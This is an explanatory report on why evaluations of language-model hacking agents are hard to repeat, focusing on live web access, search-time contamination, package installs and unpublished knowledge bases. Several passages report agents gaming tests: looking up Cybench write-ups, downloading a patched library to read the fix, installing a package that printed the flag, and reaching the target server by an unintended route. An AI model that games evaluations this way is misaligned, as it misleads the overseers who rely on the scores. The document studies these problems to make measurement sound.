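# Reproducibility in Evaluations of Language-Model Agents on Security Tasks: Live Internet Access and Handcrafted Knowledge Bases

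## What a security-agent test consists of and what repeating it means

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Since about 2023, academic researchers, AI companies and government institutes have tested such agents on hacking by giving them a vulnerable computer system and recording whether they break in. Companies and governments use the scores to judge how dangerous a model is and who should have access to it. The scores are only useful for this if repeating a test would give roughly the same result, and two common features of these tests make that uncertain. Live internet access lets the agent search the open web during the test. A handcrafted knowledge base gives the agent a store of notes that its designers selected or wrote themselves and often did not publish.

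### One run, from prompt to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four past hacking competitions and a common framework for running agents on them. In a CTF task, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind one or more deliberate weaknesses, and whoever submits the flag has solved the task. The 40 tasks date from 2022 to 2024 and cover areas including cryptography, web security and forensics. Their difficulty is measured by how long the first human team to solve each task took in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

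In the task MOTP ("multiple one-time password"), from a Hong Kong competition, the target is a login page that asks for a username, a password and three one-time codes. A run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task, starts with a prompt that describes the model as a cybersecurity expert, tells it that it can issue commands to a Linux terminal, lists the files it has been given, and states the goal: "You are trying to capture the flag on otp:80" (the address of the login page). The prompt includes the expert description because early versions led models to refuse on ethical grounds, so the researchers added wording to make clear that the exercise was legitimate.

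The agent works in a sandbox, here a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The login page runs on a server in a separate container, which the agent can reach only over a private network. Both containers hold the page's source code, but the agent's copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the server to get the real one.

From there the run is a loop. At step $t$ the model reads its memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$ containing an action $a_t$, usually a single command. The framework executes the command on the environment, which changes from state $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and returns the output $o_t$. The scaffold (the program around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules) then updates the memory:

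$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t), \qquad s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The standard Cybench scaffold keeps only the original prompt and the last three responses and outputs in memory, so the model has to include a running plan and a log of its past commands in every response.

In one MOTP run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read four of the files, noticed that `login.php` contains a user called "admin" with the password "admin", and then fetched the login page. An attacker still has to get past the three codes. The code-checking file compares them using PHP's loose equality operator, `==`, which converts values of different types before comparing them, so the boolean value `true` counts as equal to almost any text. An attacker who sends `true` in place of each code passes all three checks, and the server returns the flag. None of the eight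 models tested did this unaided, but GPT-4o succeeded when the researchers broke the task into five guiding questions.

A run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its steps, 15 in this case. An automatic scorer gives 1 if the answer matches the correct flag or if the flag appears in the output of any command, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on how the agent got the flag, so breaking the login earns the same mark as copying the flag from a write-up, a published account of how someone solved the task. Write-ups exist for many competition tasks, and auditors have since caught agents looking up Cybench solutions during runs.

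### Other kinds of task, and who uses the scores

CTF tasks are puzzles built to be solved, while other tests use real flaws in real software. Each flaw in the public catalogue has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. In a CVE task, the agent must exploit one of these flaws in a vulnerable copy of the software. The benchmark CVE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 web applications with such flaws.

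A penetration test is a simulated attack on a whole system or network, in which the agent has to find several weaknesses and chain them together. Evaluators often run these tests on a "cyber range", an artificial network of several machines. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, describe a trade-off between stable results and realism. Small single-step tasks give stable results, but real attacks are long, and some exploits work only some of the time. The EternalBlue attack on Windows, for example, often fails and sometimes crashes the target machine, which ruins every later step that needs that machine. A realistic penetration test is therefore somewhat hard to repeat even without an internet connection or a knowledge base.

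The first users of the scores are the models' developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ties its evaluations to the company's policy on catastrophic risk and to its compliance with Californian and European rules. Anthropic also considers input from outside testers when deciding whether to launch a model. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber tests of its own plus cyber-range tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In these tests, the model was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, and Anthropic let it search source code for vulnerabilities, which the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had blocked. Governments also commission tests or run their own. The testing company Irregular works for both developers and governments, according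 to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

Cybench has become too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it on all ten attempts, and the company's September 2026 system card lists harder exploit-writing tests instead. Cybench is still a good example to study because its tasks, prompts, code and logs are public.

### What a score depends on

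A score depends on at least seven things: the model snapshot, the scaffold, the tools, the task environment, the information the agent can reach, the date, and chance. Cybench and its successors provide examples of each.

A model snapshot is one exact, dated version of a model, and a single product name can cover several snapshots. In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this was partly because testers had used two different versions of Mythos Preview. The early version performed very close to GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

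The scaffold and tools matter even when the model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran two models under four scaffolds, gave each three attempts per task, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (reflection, plan, log, one command) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Command only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Interactive terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
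| Standard plus web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

The interactive terminal helped one model and hurt the other, GPT-4o. In at least some runs, GPT-4o did worse because it kept leaving out the newline character that makes a terminal execute a command. In one run with a budget of 15 steps, it took eight more steps to correct the mistake, then repeated it. A low score caused by this mistake is poor evidence about hacking ability. The best model tested by the US and UK government AI institutes averaged 26.5% on Cybench, but the institutes used a different scaffold and 100 steps instead of 15, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

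The task environment includes the target, its current state and the scorer. Anthropic's perfect Cybench result for Mythos Preview covers 35 of the 40 tasks because the company's infrastructure could not run the other five. In the same document, Anthropic warned that scores for its older models might differ from those published earlier because it had found its scorer marking some correct answers wrong. If an evaluator doesn't reset the target between runs, a result can also reflect an earlier agent's work. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money.

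The five guiding questions for MOTP show how much a little information can help. Web search supplies less predictable information. On the task Walking to the Seaside, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for how to communicate with network services from Python, found a suitable library, and used it to write a script. A human professional would do the same, and it is reasonable to test, but a web search can also return the task's solution.

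The date of a test matters partly because a model may have seen the solutions to older tasks in its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked recent competitions for Cybench. They cite an earlier study on university-level CTF tasks in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may have been harder, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that Claude 3 had seen solutions to the 2022 tasks. Every Cybench task now predates the training cutoff of current models.

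Then there is chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs with an identical set-up can go different ways. Suppose that an agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on a single attempt. Over $n$ tasks, the expected pass rates with one attempt and with the best of three are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^3\right].$$

A task that the agent passes one time in three adds 0.33 to the expected number of tasks solved with one attempt, and 0.70 to the expected number solved with the best of three. Under the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 40 tasks with one attempt and 7 with the best of three. With one attempt, it missed the easiest task, which the first human team had solved in two minutes. Evaluators also allow different numbers of attempts. The UK institute averages over single attempts at its CTF tasks, while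 OpenAI reports whether its models solve a task within 12 attempts.

In the table above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task with web search, rising from 17.5% to 20%, and GPT-4o solved one fewer. Both changes could easily be luck. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of just six of the 40 tasks and its results on the rest were certain, its single-attempt pass rate would still vary between rounds with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't show whether web access helped.

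### What live access and a knowledge base leave uncontrolled

A knowledge base usually works by retrieval. The designers split their documents into short passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent needs help, the scaffold turns its question into a vector $q$ the same way and compares it with each passage vector $d$, often by the cosine of the angle between them, $q \cdot d / (\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert)$. It then pastes the few closest passages into the prompt. The language model itself does not change. This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and three of the hacking-agent papers that Happe and Cito reviewed use it. Rebuilding such an agent requires the documents, the splitting rule, the model that makes the vectors, and the number of passages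 that go into the prompt. Changing any of these may change what the agent reads at the same point in the same task.

In a closed sandbox, the output $o_t$ at each step of the loop depends on the agent's command and the state of the containers, which an evaluator can save and restore later. Live internet access adds another input, the state of the web at that moment, meaning which pages exist, how the search engine ranks them, and whether a site responds. The evaluator controls none of this and usually can't restore it afterwards, so they can't hold constant the information the agent can reach or the effect of the date. One of the tools, the search engine, also changes without notice. Chance becomes harder to measure too, because a difference between two runs might come from the model's random choices or from the web.

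A handcrafted knowledge base enters the agent's loop through the memory that the model reads before it acts. Its designers can keep a copy and use it again a year later, so the information and part of the scaffold are fixed for them. Other teams have no control over either and don't know what they contain.

### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of the field's journals and conference papers, has standard words for these situations. They turn on who redoes the work and with what. The "what" is artifacts, meaning the digital objects behind a study, such as its software, scripts and data. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, the definitions run as follows:

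- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own result.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can get the same result using the original authors' artifacts.
- Replicability: an independent group can get the same result using artifacts that it developed completely independently.

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced a swap in the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated", which brought computing into line with other sciences. A paper that earned a "replicated" badge before mid-May 2020 was reproduced in today's terms.

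The full definitions of both reproduced and replicated results require agreement "with stated precision" over multiple trials. For an agent, agreement means the same pass rate within measured noise, not the same commands in the same order. A team that ran each task only once can't state its precision because it hasn't measured the noise.

Live internet access can undermine repeatability, the first of these levels, since even the original team may be unable to repeat its own work a few months later. An unpublished knowledge base does not affect repeatability, but it prevents reproducibility. Replication is still possible in principle, because another team could write its own notes. A similar score would strengthen the claim by suggesting that it did not depend on one particular set of notes. If the score were lower, nobody could tell whether the original claim was wrong or the original notes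 were better.

A test can produce the same score every time without being valid, that is, without measuring what its users think it measures. In an early build of Cybench, the target server was in the same environment as the agent, and an agent got into the server with one ordinary administration command instead of solving the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues noticed this when they inspected the runs by hand, and they moved the server out of the agent's reach. Had they missed it, any team that downloaded their code could have reproduced that pass, even though it did not demonstrate the skill the task was meant to test.

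Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an early snapshot to outside testers, who ran it on cyber ranges. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. This test is probably a better guide to real danger than a set of 40 puzzles, but no other team can run it because the ranges and the snapshot are private.

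## Why a live internet connection makes a test hard to repeat

The techniques and solutions an agent can find online change from one test date to the next, and changes in either can affect its score. Solutions probably make a test harder to repeat than techniques do, because a single page can turn a certain failure into a pass.

### Research or looking up the answer

Human competitors usually begin a CTF task by searching for the kind of weakness involved and for related cases. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, treat such searches as normal and call them cheating only when an agent relies on an earlier write-up. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, applied a similar rule when they audited agents on Cybench tasks. They accepted reading documentation and searching for "RSA padding oracle attack", a general code-breaking technique, but not searching for "glacierctf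 slcg writeup", which names a competition and a task.

An agent can find the answer to a test without searching for it. An agent attacking MOTP might search for ways to abuse PHP's loose equality and find a write-up of MOTP among the results. Kouremetis and colleagues judged searches by intent, looking for signs such as a competition's name in the query. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents answering medical exam questions and looked at what they retrieved. The MOTP run could therefore count as clean by the first standard and contaminated by the second.

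CVE tasks are harder to classify, because real attackers use published exploits. Exploit-DB, a public collection, holds 46,991 of them, and the hacking toolkit Metasploit has another 2,628, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests asking whether the agent used information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. By this test, using a ready-made exploit is fair if the evaluator wants to imitate an attack on unpatched software, but not if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can write an exploit itself. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, adds that only the evaluator's intent matters here. An agent can therefore spoil the measurement by searching even if it was never told not to.

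### A simple model of the score

Let $s$ be the chance that an agent solves a task unaided, and let $q(t)$ be the chance that a run which would otherwise fail finds a usable solution online at date $t$. The pass rate is then

$$P(t) = s + (1-s)\,q(t).$$

Suppose $s = 0.30$. If few solutions are online and $q = 0.05$, the agent passes $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 33.5\%$ of the time. If $q$ later rises to 0.40, the agent passes 58% of the time, even though its model and code haven't changed.

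A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. A better agent with $s = 0.50$, tested at the earlier date, would score 52.5% and appear weaker than the first agent tested at the later date. Readers can't detect this problem from the score alone, because a pass rate of 58% could come from $s = 0.30$ with $q = 0.40$, or from $s = 0.58$ with no lookups.

Wang and colleagues separated three levels of leak: the agent finds pages about the benchmark, the text of the question, or the answer itself. Only finding the answer helped consistently. In 39 cases on one set of exam questions, the share of correct predictions rose from 8% just before the agent found the answer to 90% just after.

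The model rests on several assumptions:

- The snapshot, scaffold and task stay the same, and ordinary research on the web doesn't change $s$. If someone publishes a good tutorial on the relevant attack, $s$ rises as well, and the score drifts without any cheating.
- Searching costs nothing. In reality an agent can waste its limited steps on useless searches and end up below $s$.
- Tasks are alike, or at least $s$ and $q$ are unrelated across tasks. Otherwise the averages mislead. Take two tasks with $s$ of 0.6 and 0, and an average $q$ of 0.40. If only the easier task has a write-up, with $q = 0.8$, the average pass rate is 46%. If only the harder task has one, it is 70%.

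Counting only the clean passes can give a rate below $s$, because agents also look up answers to tasks they could have solved. This probably happened in the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, where clean passes became more common after the researchers told agents not to cheat.

### Search results change

An agent's search tool usually sends the query to a commercial search service and gets back a short list of links. The provider can change its index and ranking at any time. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran several thousand queries twice, about two months apart, in summer 2025. For Google's ordinary results, 45% of the links that appeared in either round appeared in both, which would mean about six shared links between two lists of ten. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its results, the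 figure was 18%, or about three shared links between two lists of ten.

The range of topics in the results stayed fairly stable, so an agent searching for how a common attack works will probably find an explanation both times, perhaps on a different site. But a write-up of one obscure CTF task may exist on only a page or two, and could easily be among the links that drop out. The queries were about subjects such as politics, science and shopping, so results for narrow technical searches may drift faster or slower.

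Some search tools return a written answer instead of links, which adds the randomness of a second language model. Kirsten and colleagues asked five such systems questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, then asked them again five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the answers switched, even though the researchers had turned down the randomness wherever the system allowed it.

Evaluators can't pin a search engine to one snapshot, though they often can with a model. The benchmark *VistaHop* (2026) uses Google results through a paid service that exposes no fixed version of the ranking model, so it records each query and the ranked results instead. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) used Tavily, a search service that doesn't disclose its index or ranking, and concluded that nobody could repeat a run exactly. The researchers expected this variation to affect how many searches an agent needs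 but not whether it can find the answer, because their questions concern well-documented facts that many sites repeat. A CTF task with only one write-up lacks that redundancy, so a change in the search results can determine whether the agent finds the write-up at all.

Services also shut down. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired its public Bing search APIs, which let programs query Bing. An evaluator rerunning a test that used them has to substitute another search engine, and the choice may matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave three research agents the same 100 medical exam questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60% of them, Step Deep Research for 9%, and Valyu for none. The agents ran on different models, so the search systems may not explain the whole gap. But Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database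 of medical papers, and its rate rose to 78% on questions drawn from PubMed articles.

### Pages change and disappear

In October 2026, Zhang revisited web pages that question-answering systems had cited as evidence in 2023 (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). Of 6,156 claim-source pairs, 11.0% had a dead link, and 36.4% failed for another reason, such as the site blocking the request. Another 12.2% returned a success code but no usable content, such as an error page or a bot check. Zhang could still compare the remaining 40.5% with the original claim. Among the surviving pages that had supported their claim in 2023, only 5.8% no longer did.

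Losing access to a page was therefore much more common than finding its content changed. The exact figures depend on Zhang's set-up, which fetched pages from a single location with a simple downloader. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a longer-term Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone by October 2023.

Security sites also go offline or stop being updated. *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021) examined the outside websites that CVE records cited for the first announcement of a flaw. The two most cited were SecurityTracker, which had stopped updating in 2018, and VUPEN, which had gone offline.

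There is some evidence that average scores can stay stable as the web changes. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a property to rent, and checked their claims against the live pages they cited. When one set of saved outputs was scored again, the mean fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. But three agents that were run afresh 30 days apart, and scored promptly each time, showed no systematic decline. An agent that starts again can adapt to the current web, at least when a task has many acceptable answers. If one flat is no longer available, the agent can recommend another. The same may not be true of a CTF task, which has only one flag, because an agent that can't solve the task itself may depend on a single write-up still being online.

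### Write-ups accumulate after the training cut-off

Competitors and organisers normally post write-ups of a new CTF task only after the competition, and CAISI notes that many Cybench tasks have such write-ups. Researchers may then include the task in a public benchmark, which puts more copies of the answer online. The NYU CTF Bench, for example, has a Python package that gives access to all its flags. Lee and colleagues found that one agent installed the package during a run and printed the flag for its own task. Public logs of successful runs can also serve as solutions.

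Evidence from medical benchmarks fits this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that one agent retrieved explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which dates from 2022, but only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. The benchmarks contain different questions, and the agent took more steps on MedMCQA, so age may not fully explain the difference. Following the same tasks over several years would give better evidence. In principle, $q(t)$ can also fall if a blog closes or a search engine stops listing it.

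Choosing tasks newer than the model's training data guards against training contamination, where the model saw the solutions in training, but not against search-time contamination, where the agent finds them online during the run. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, a competition takes place in March, players post write-ups in April, and an evaluator tests the model in June. The agent can then download solutions that the model can't have memorised.

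Training contamination inflates a model snapshot's score by roughly the same amount whenever someone repeats the test, because the snapshot's memory doesn't change. The result is therefore repeatable, though not valid. Search-time contamination varies with the date, so it damages repeatability as well as validity.

### Package managers deliver newer software

Some evaluators leave the internet connected because agents need to install software. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), one task prompt says that the agent can install programs with `apt-get` and Python packages with `pip`. Unless the agent specifies a version, `pip` normally fetches the newest compatible one, so the agent's tools depend on the date of the run. A newer release might add an attack that makes a task easy, or change a function and break a script that would have worked with the older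 release.

Package downloads can also reveal answers. CAISI once left internet access on for installing packages while testing agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that maintainers have since fixed. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code. An agent could do the same in a CVE task on open-source software, since comparing the patched and vulnerable versions shows where the flaw was.

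The target can change in the same way. Many benchmarks supply Dockerfiles, which are recipes for building containers, and a Dockerfile that downloads current packages can produce a different container each time. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes an experiment that rebuilt containers from their Dockerfiles and measured how much the package versions had changed. It also cites earlier research in which many Dockerfiles that had once worked later failed to build. If a newer package fixes the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit, the task becomes impossible and the score falls. Installing packages from a frozen mirror would prevent this.

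### Sites block some runs and not others

An agent can't use a write-up if the website hosting it blocks automated browsers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 websites with automated browsers in four configurations. Between 7% and 15% of the sites blocked the browsers, depending on the configuration, and the researchers attributed 82% of the blocking to bot detection. Of the web measurement papers they surveyed, 83% did not report blocking.

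The choice of tool can determine what an agent reads. In Zhang's study, about a fifth of all pages blocked a simple downloader, but a full browser received a success code for 43.5% of these. An agent with a browser may find a solution on a page that returns an error to an agent using the command-line program `curl`. Block rates also depend on the time and the computer's internet address. If a team launches a hundred runs at once from one address, it might exceed a site's rate limit, so that only the first few runs read the page.

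Site owners increasingly restrict AI programs. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Much of this restriction applies to programs that collect training data rather than agents that fetch pages during a task. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the top million websites fully disallowed OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, while 6.5% disallowed the crawler that fetches pages for its users. Site owners state these rules in a file called `robots.txt`, which programs can ignore, as `curl` does. Still, *TimeWarp* (2026) lists anti-bot measures among its reasons for testing web agents away from the live web, and describes them as likely to become more restrictive.

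Losing access to one site can noticeably change an agent's score. NIST reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked its agents from Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

### One run can affect the next

An agent with a command line can write to the web as well as read it. If it uploaded its notes to a public site, posted a question on a forum or published some code, a later run that found this material would start with a hint. Something similar happened in RAND's tests, where one model built on another's progress on a shared target. Lee and colleagues had to prevent a milder form of this problem when they entered several agents in live competitions under one team account, because once one agent solved a task, the others would have seen it marked as solved. They built a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the competition, to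 keep a separate record for each agent.

Shared traces also make error bars too narrow. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a pass rate assumes that runs are independent. Suppose instead that any two runs have correlation $r$, because they can find the same traces. If the result of one run has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $n$ results contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean, and from that the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

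$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 100 runs and $r = 0.05$, the variance is 5.95 times as large as the usual formula implies, so the runs carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. For a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about ±10 percentage points to about ±24. Adding more runs barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 20 here, and even a thousand runs would be equivalent to only 19.6 independent ones.

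Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, applied the same formula to language models that judged each item ten times. On one part of their data, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave less information than two independent ones. Those figures don't apply to security agents. Repeated attempts at one task tend to agree because some tasks are easy and others are hard. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on a single task. The relevant $r$ is the correlation that remains after accounting for task difficulty.

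The value of 0.05 for $r$ is only an illustration, but the pass-rate model suggests that it is plausible. Suppose that $q$ is 0.05 on half of possible test dates and 0.40 on the rest, which gives pass rates of 33.5% and 58%. Runs on the same date share the same $q$, even if no agent leaves anything behind. The variance between dates is then 0.015 and the total variance of a single run is 0.248, so $r$ is about 0.06. A hundred runs on one date would give about as much information as 14 runs on separately chosen dates.

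A team can't detect the effect of an online write-up from a single batch, because a write-up that helps every run raises the average without making the results look more scattered. The team would have to repeat the whole batch on several dates. If traces build up during a batch, later runs will pass more often than earlier ones, and a single value of $r$ will no longer describe the problem.

Comparisons between agents are less distorted if the evaluator runs the agents at the same time, as *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends, because they all have access to nearly the same web. Some distortion remains because the agents may search differently and because lookups help a weaker agent more. If $q$ is 0.40 for both, agents with $s$ of 0.30 and 0.50 score 58% and 70%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

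## Why handcrafted knowledge bases make a result hard to repeat

Only the owners of an unpublished knowledge base can rerun a test that depends on it. The knowledge base may also contain part of the test's answer, in which case even an exact rerun gives a misleading score.

### What the stores contain and who fills them

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used a very small knowledge base. Their system has a planner that explores a website and calls on six specialist agents, including one for SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form). The researchers searched the web by hand and picked five or six documents for each specialist, at most 36 in all. They tested the system on 14 flaws in real web software, all published after the model's training data ended. They gave the agents no description of the flaws and made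 sure the agents didn't look them up with a search engine. With GPT-4, the system exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded on 18% of single attempts. The researchers withheld their code and prompts, and the paper doesn't list the documents in the knowledge base.

CRAKEN, an agent from New York University, has a far larger store. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,298 write-ups of CTF tasks from GitHub and Hugging Face. They also built two separate stores, one with 135 short attack scripts and one with 4,656 code snippets. CRAKEN adds retrieval to an existing agent in which a planner delegates jobs to executors. At each handover, the retrieval system uses the store to write a hint for the executor. The researchers left out every CSAW write-up because the 200 test tasks came from the CSAW competitions. They published their code and datasets.

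The agent in *PentestAgent* (2024) builds its own knowledge base by identifying the software on the target, searching the web for known attacks on it, and saving what it finds for later retrieval. Its developers tested it on vulnerable containers from VulHub, a public collection, and on challenges from the practice site HackTheBox. They barred the agent from VulHub's repository, presumably because it explains how to exploit the containers. The paper prints simplified prompts and describes the framework and benchmark as public, but it doesn't mention releasing the pages the agent collected.

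In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) tested an agent of the same name on 14 attacks against a small simulated company network. When an action succeeds, the agent stores the command with a sentence about its purpose. Later, it retrieves the three stored actions whose purposes best match its current plan, and a language model chooses between those three and a newly proposed action. The researchers filled the store by having the agent carry out five of the 14 test tasks, basic ones such as writing a file or stealing credentials. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, criticise AutoAttacker's lack of open-source code. The project's demonstration page has videos of the attacks, but other researchers can't use them to rerun the attacks.

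| Agent | What the store holds | Who chose it | When, relative to the test | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams, by Zhu and colleagues | 5–6 web documents per specialist | The researchers, by hand | Before the runs, but possibly after they chose the flaws | The paper, without code, prompts or documents |
| CRAKEN, by Shao and colleagues | 1,298 write-ups, with scripts and code in separate stores | The researchers, from public collections | After the tasks existed, without write-ups from the tested competitions | Code, datasets and prompts |
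| *PentestAgent* | Web pages about attacks on the target's software | The agent, by live search | During the test | Framework, benchmark and simplified prompts |
| AutoAttacker, by Xu and colleagues | Commands that worked earlier | The agent, from tasks the researchers picked | During the test, from other test tasks | Prompt templates and videos |

Only the first two stores are strictly handcrafted. For the other two, the designers chose the search rules or the practice tasks and software did the rest, but outsiders face much the same difficulties with them.

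Less is public about the notes behind three other agents. The penetration-testing system in *VulnBot* (2025) has a "Memory Retriever" that supports its planner. A survey, *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), lists an agent called RapidPen as having a retrieval-based executor and marks it as not open. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) reports that PenHeal, which both finds and fixes flaws, has 31% better detection coverage than the earlier PentestGPT. The survey's summary doesn't mention any outside knowledge that PenHeal uses. Someone who compares agents through surveys like these can easily credit the model with results that came from the notes.

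### Missing notes and missing settings

A team that wants to check the 42% result has to collect its own 30 or so documents, and the choice could matter a great deal. CRAKEN, for example, solved 42 of its 200 tasks with the write-ups alone, but only 31 when the same model was also given the other two stores. A second team could therefore work carefully, choose plausible documents, and still score well below the original result.

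According to *AutoPentest* (2025), an earlier version of the specialist-teams paper reported 53% success on 15 flaws, or about eight flaws. The later version reported success on about six of 14. The drop may be due to the change in the set of flaws, changes to the documents or the agents, or luck in the first result. Nobody outside the team can rerun the two versions to find out.

Repeating a result requires the same retrieval settings as well as the same documents, because the settings also affect what the agent reads. Xu and colleagues state how many matches their agent retrieves and name their embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors), OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. In one of their examples, the agent tries to gain system privileges on a Windows machine, and the three best matches in the store have similarities of 0.874, 0.867 and 0.839. The top two are so close that a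 different embedding model could easily swap them. The swap wouldn't matter here, because all three passages contain the same command, `getsystem`. But if only one passage in a store has the useful command and a different model ranks it fourth instead of third, an agent that retrieves three passages never reads it.

Shao and colleagues' CRAKEN paper gives the size of the passages (4,096, without a unit) and the overlap between neighbouring ones (100), but not the embedding model or the number of passages retrieved, so anyone rebuilding CRAKEN has to find these in the code. CRAKEN also puts a language model between the knowledge base and the agent. The model grades the retrieved documents for relevance, writes a hint from them, checks the hint for unsupported claims, and rewrites the question if the search went badly. Only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7%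 of the hints failed the check for unsupported claims. Because so much is rejected, the choice of grading model affects what the agent reads roughly as directly as the choice of documents in the knowledge base.

The paper lists this procedure step by step, with a limit on the number of rounds. But the listed steps increase the counter only at the end of a round, and a round that fails on relevance or unsupported claims returns to the start before reaching that point. A team that followed the steps literally could write a program that searches forever when nothing in the store fits. The researchers' own program presumably stops, so even a small slip like this makes the paper's description a poor substitute for the code.

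### Notes that contain part of the solution

A note in a knowledge base can closely match a test task without naming it. A general introduction to SQL injection helps with hundreds of websites. An account of SQL injection in an older version of the program under attack helps much more with the task, and a write-up of the task itself leaves the agent little to do except copy commands.

Researchers can make a knowledge base too specific to the test without meaning to cheat. If an agent fails a test task because it doesn't know some trick with file uploads, its designers might add a page about file uploads and run the test again. That is a sensible improvement, but after a dozen like it, the knowledge base fits these particular tasks better than it fits hacking in general, and the score will drop on new tasks. Publishing the knowledge base would let other teams reproduce the score, but the score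 would still overstate what the agent can do on other tasks.

Zhu and colleagues write that they looked for "relevant documents for the specific vulnerability at hand". They probably mean documents about a type of flaw, such as SQL injection, since each specialist handles one type. Documents about one of the 14 flaws would have defeated the purpose of the test, because the agents were meant to find the flaws themselves. But the wording allows both readings, and only someone with the documents can check which is correct. The researchers also adapted the prompts to each vulnerability, for instance by supplying a user account. Neither the documents nor these prompts are published.

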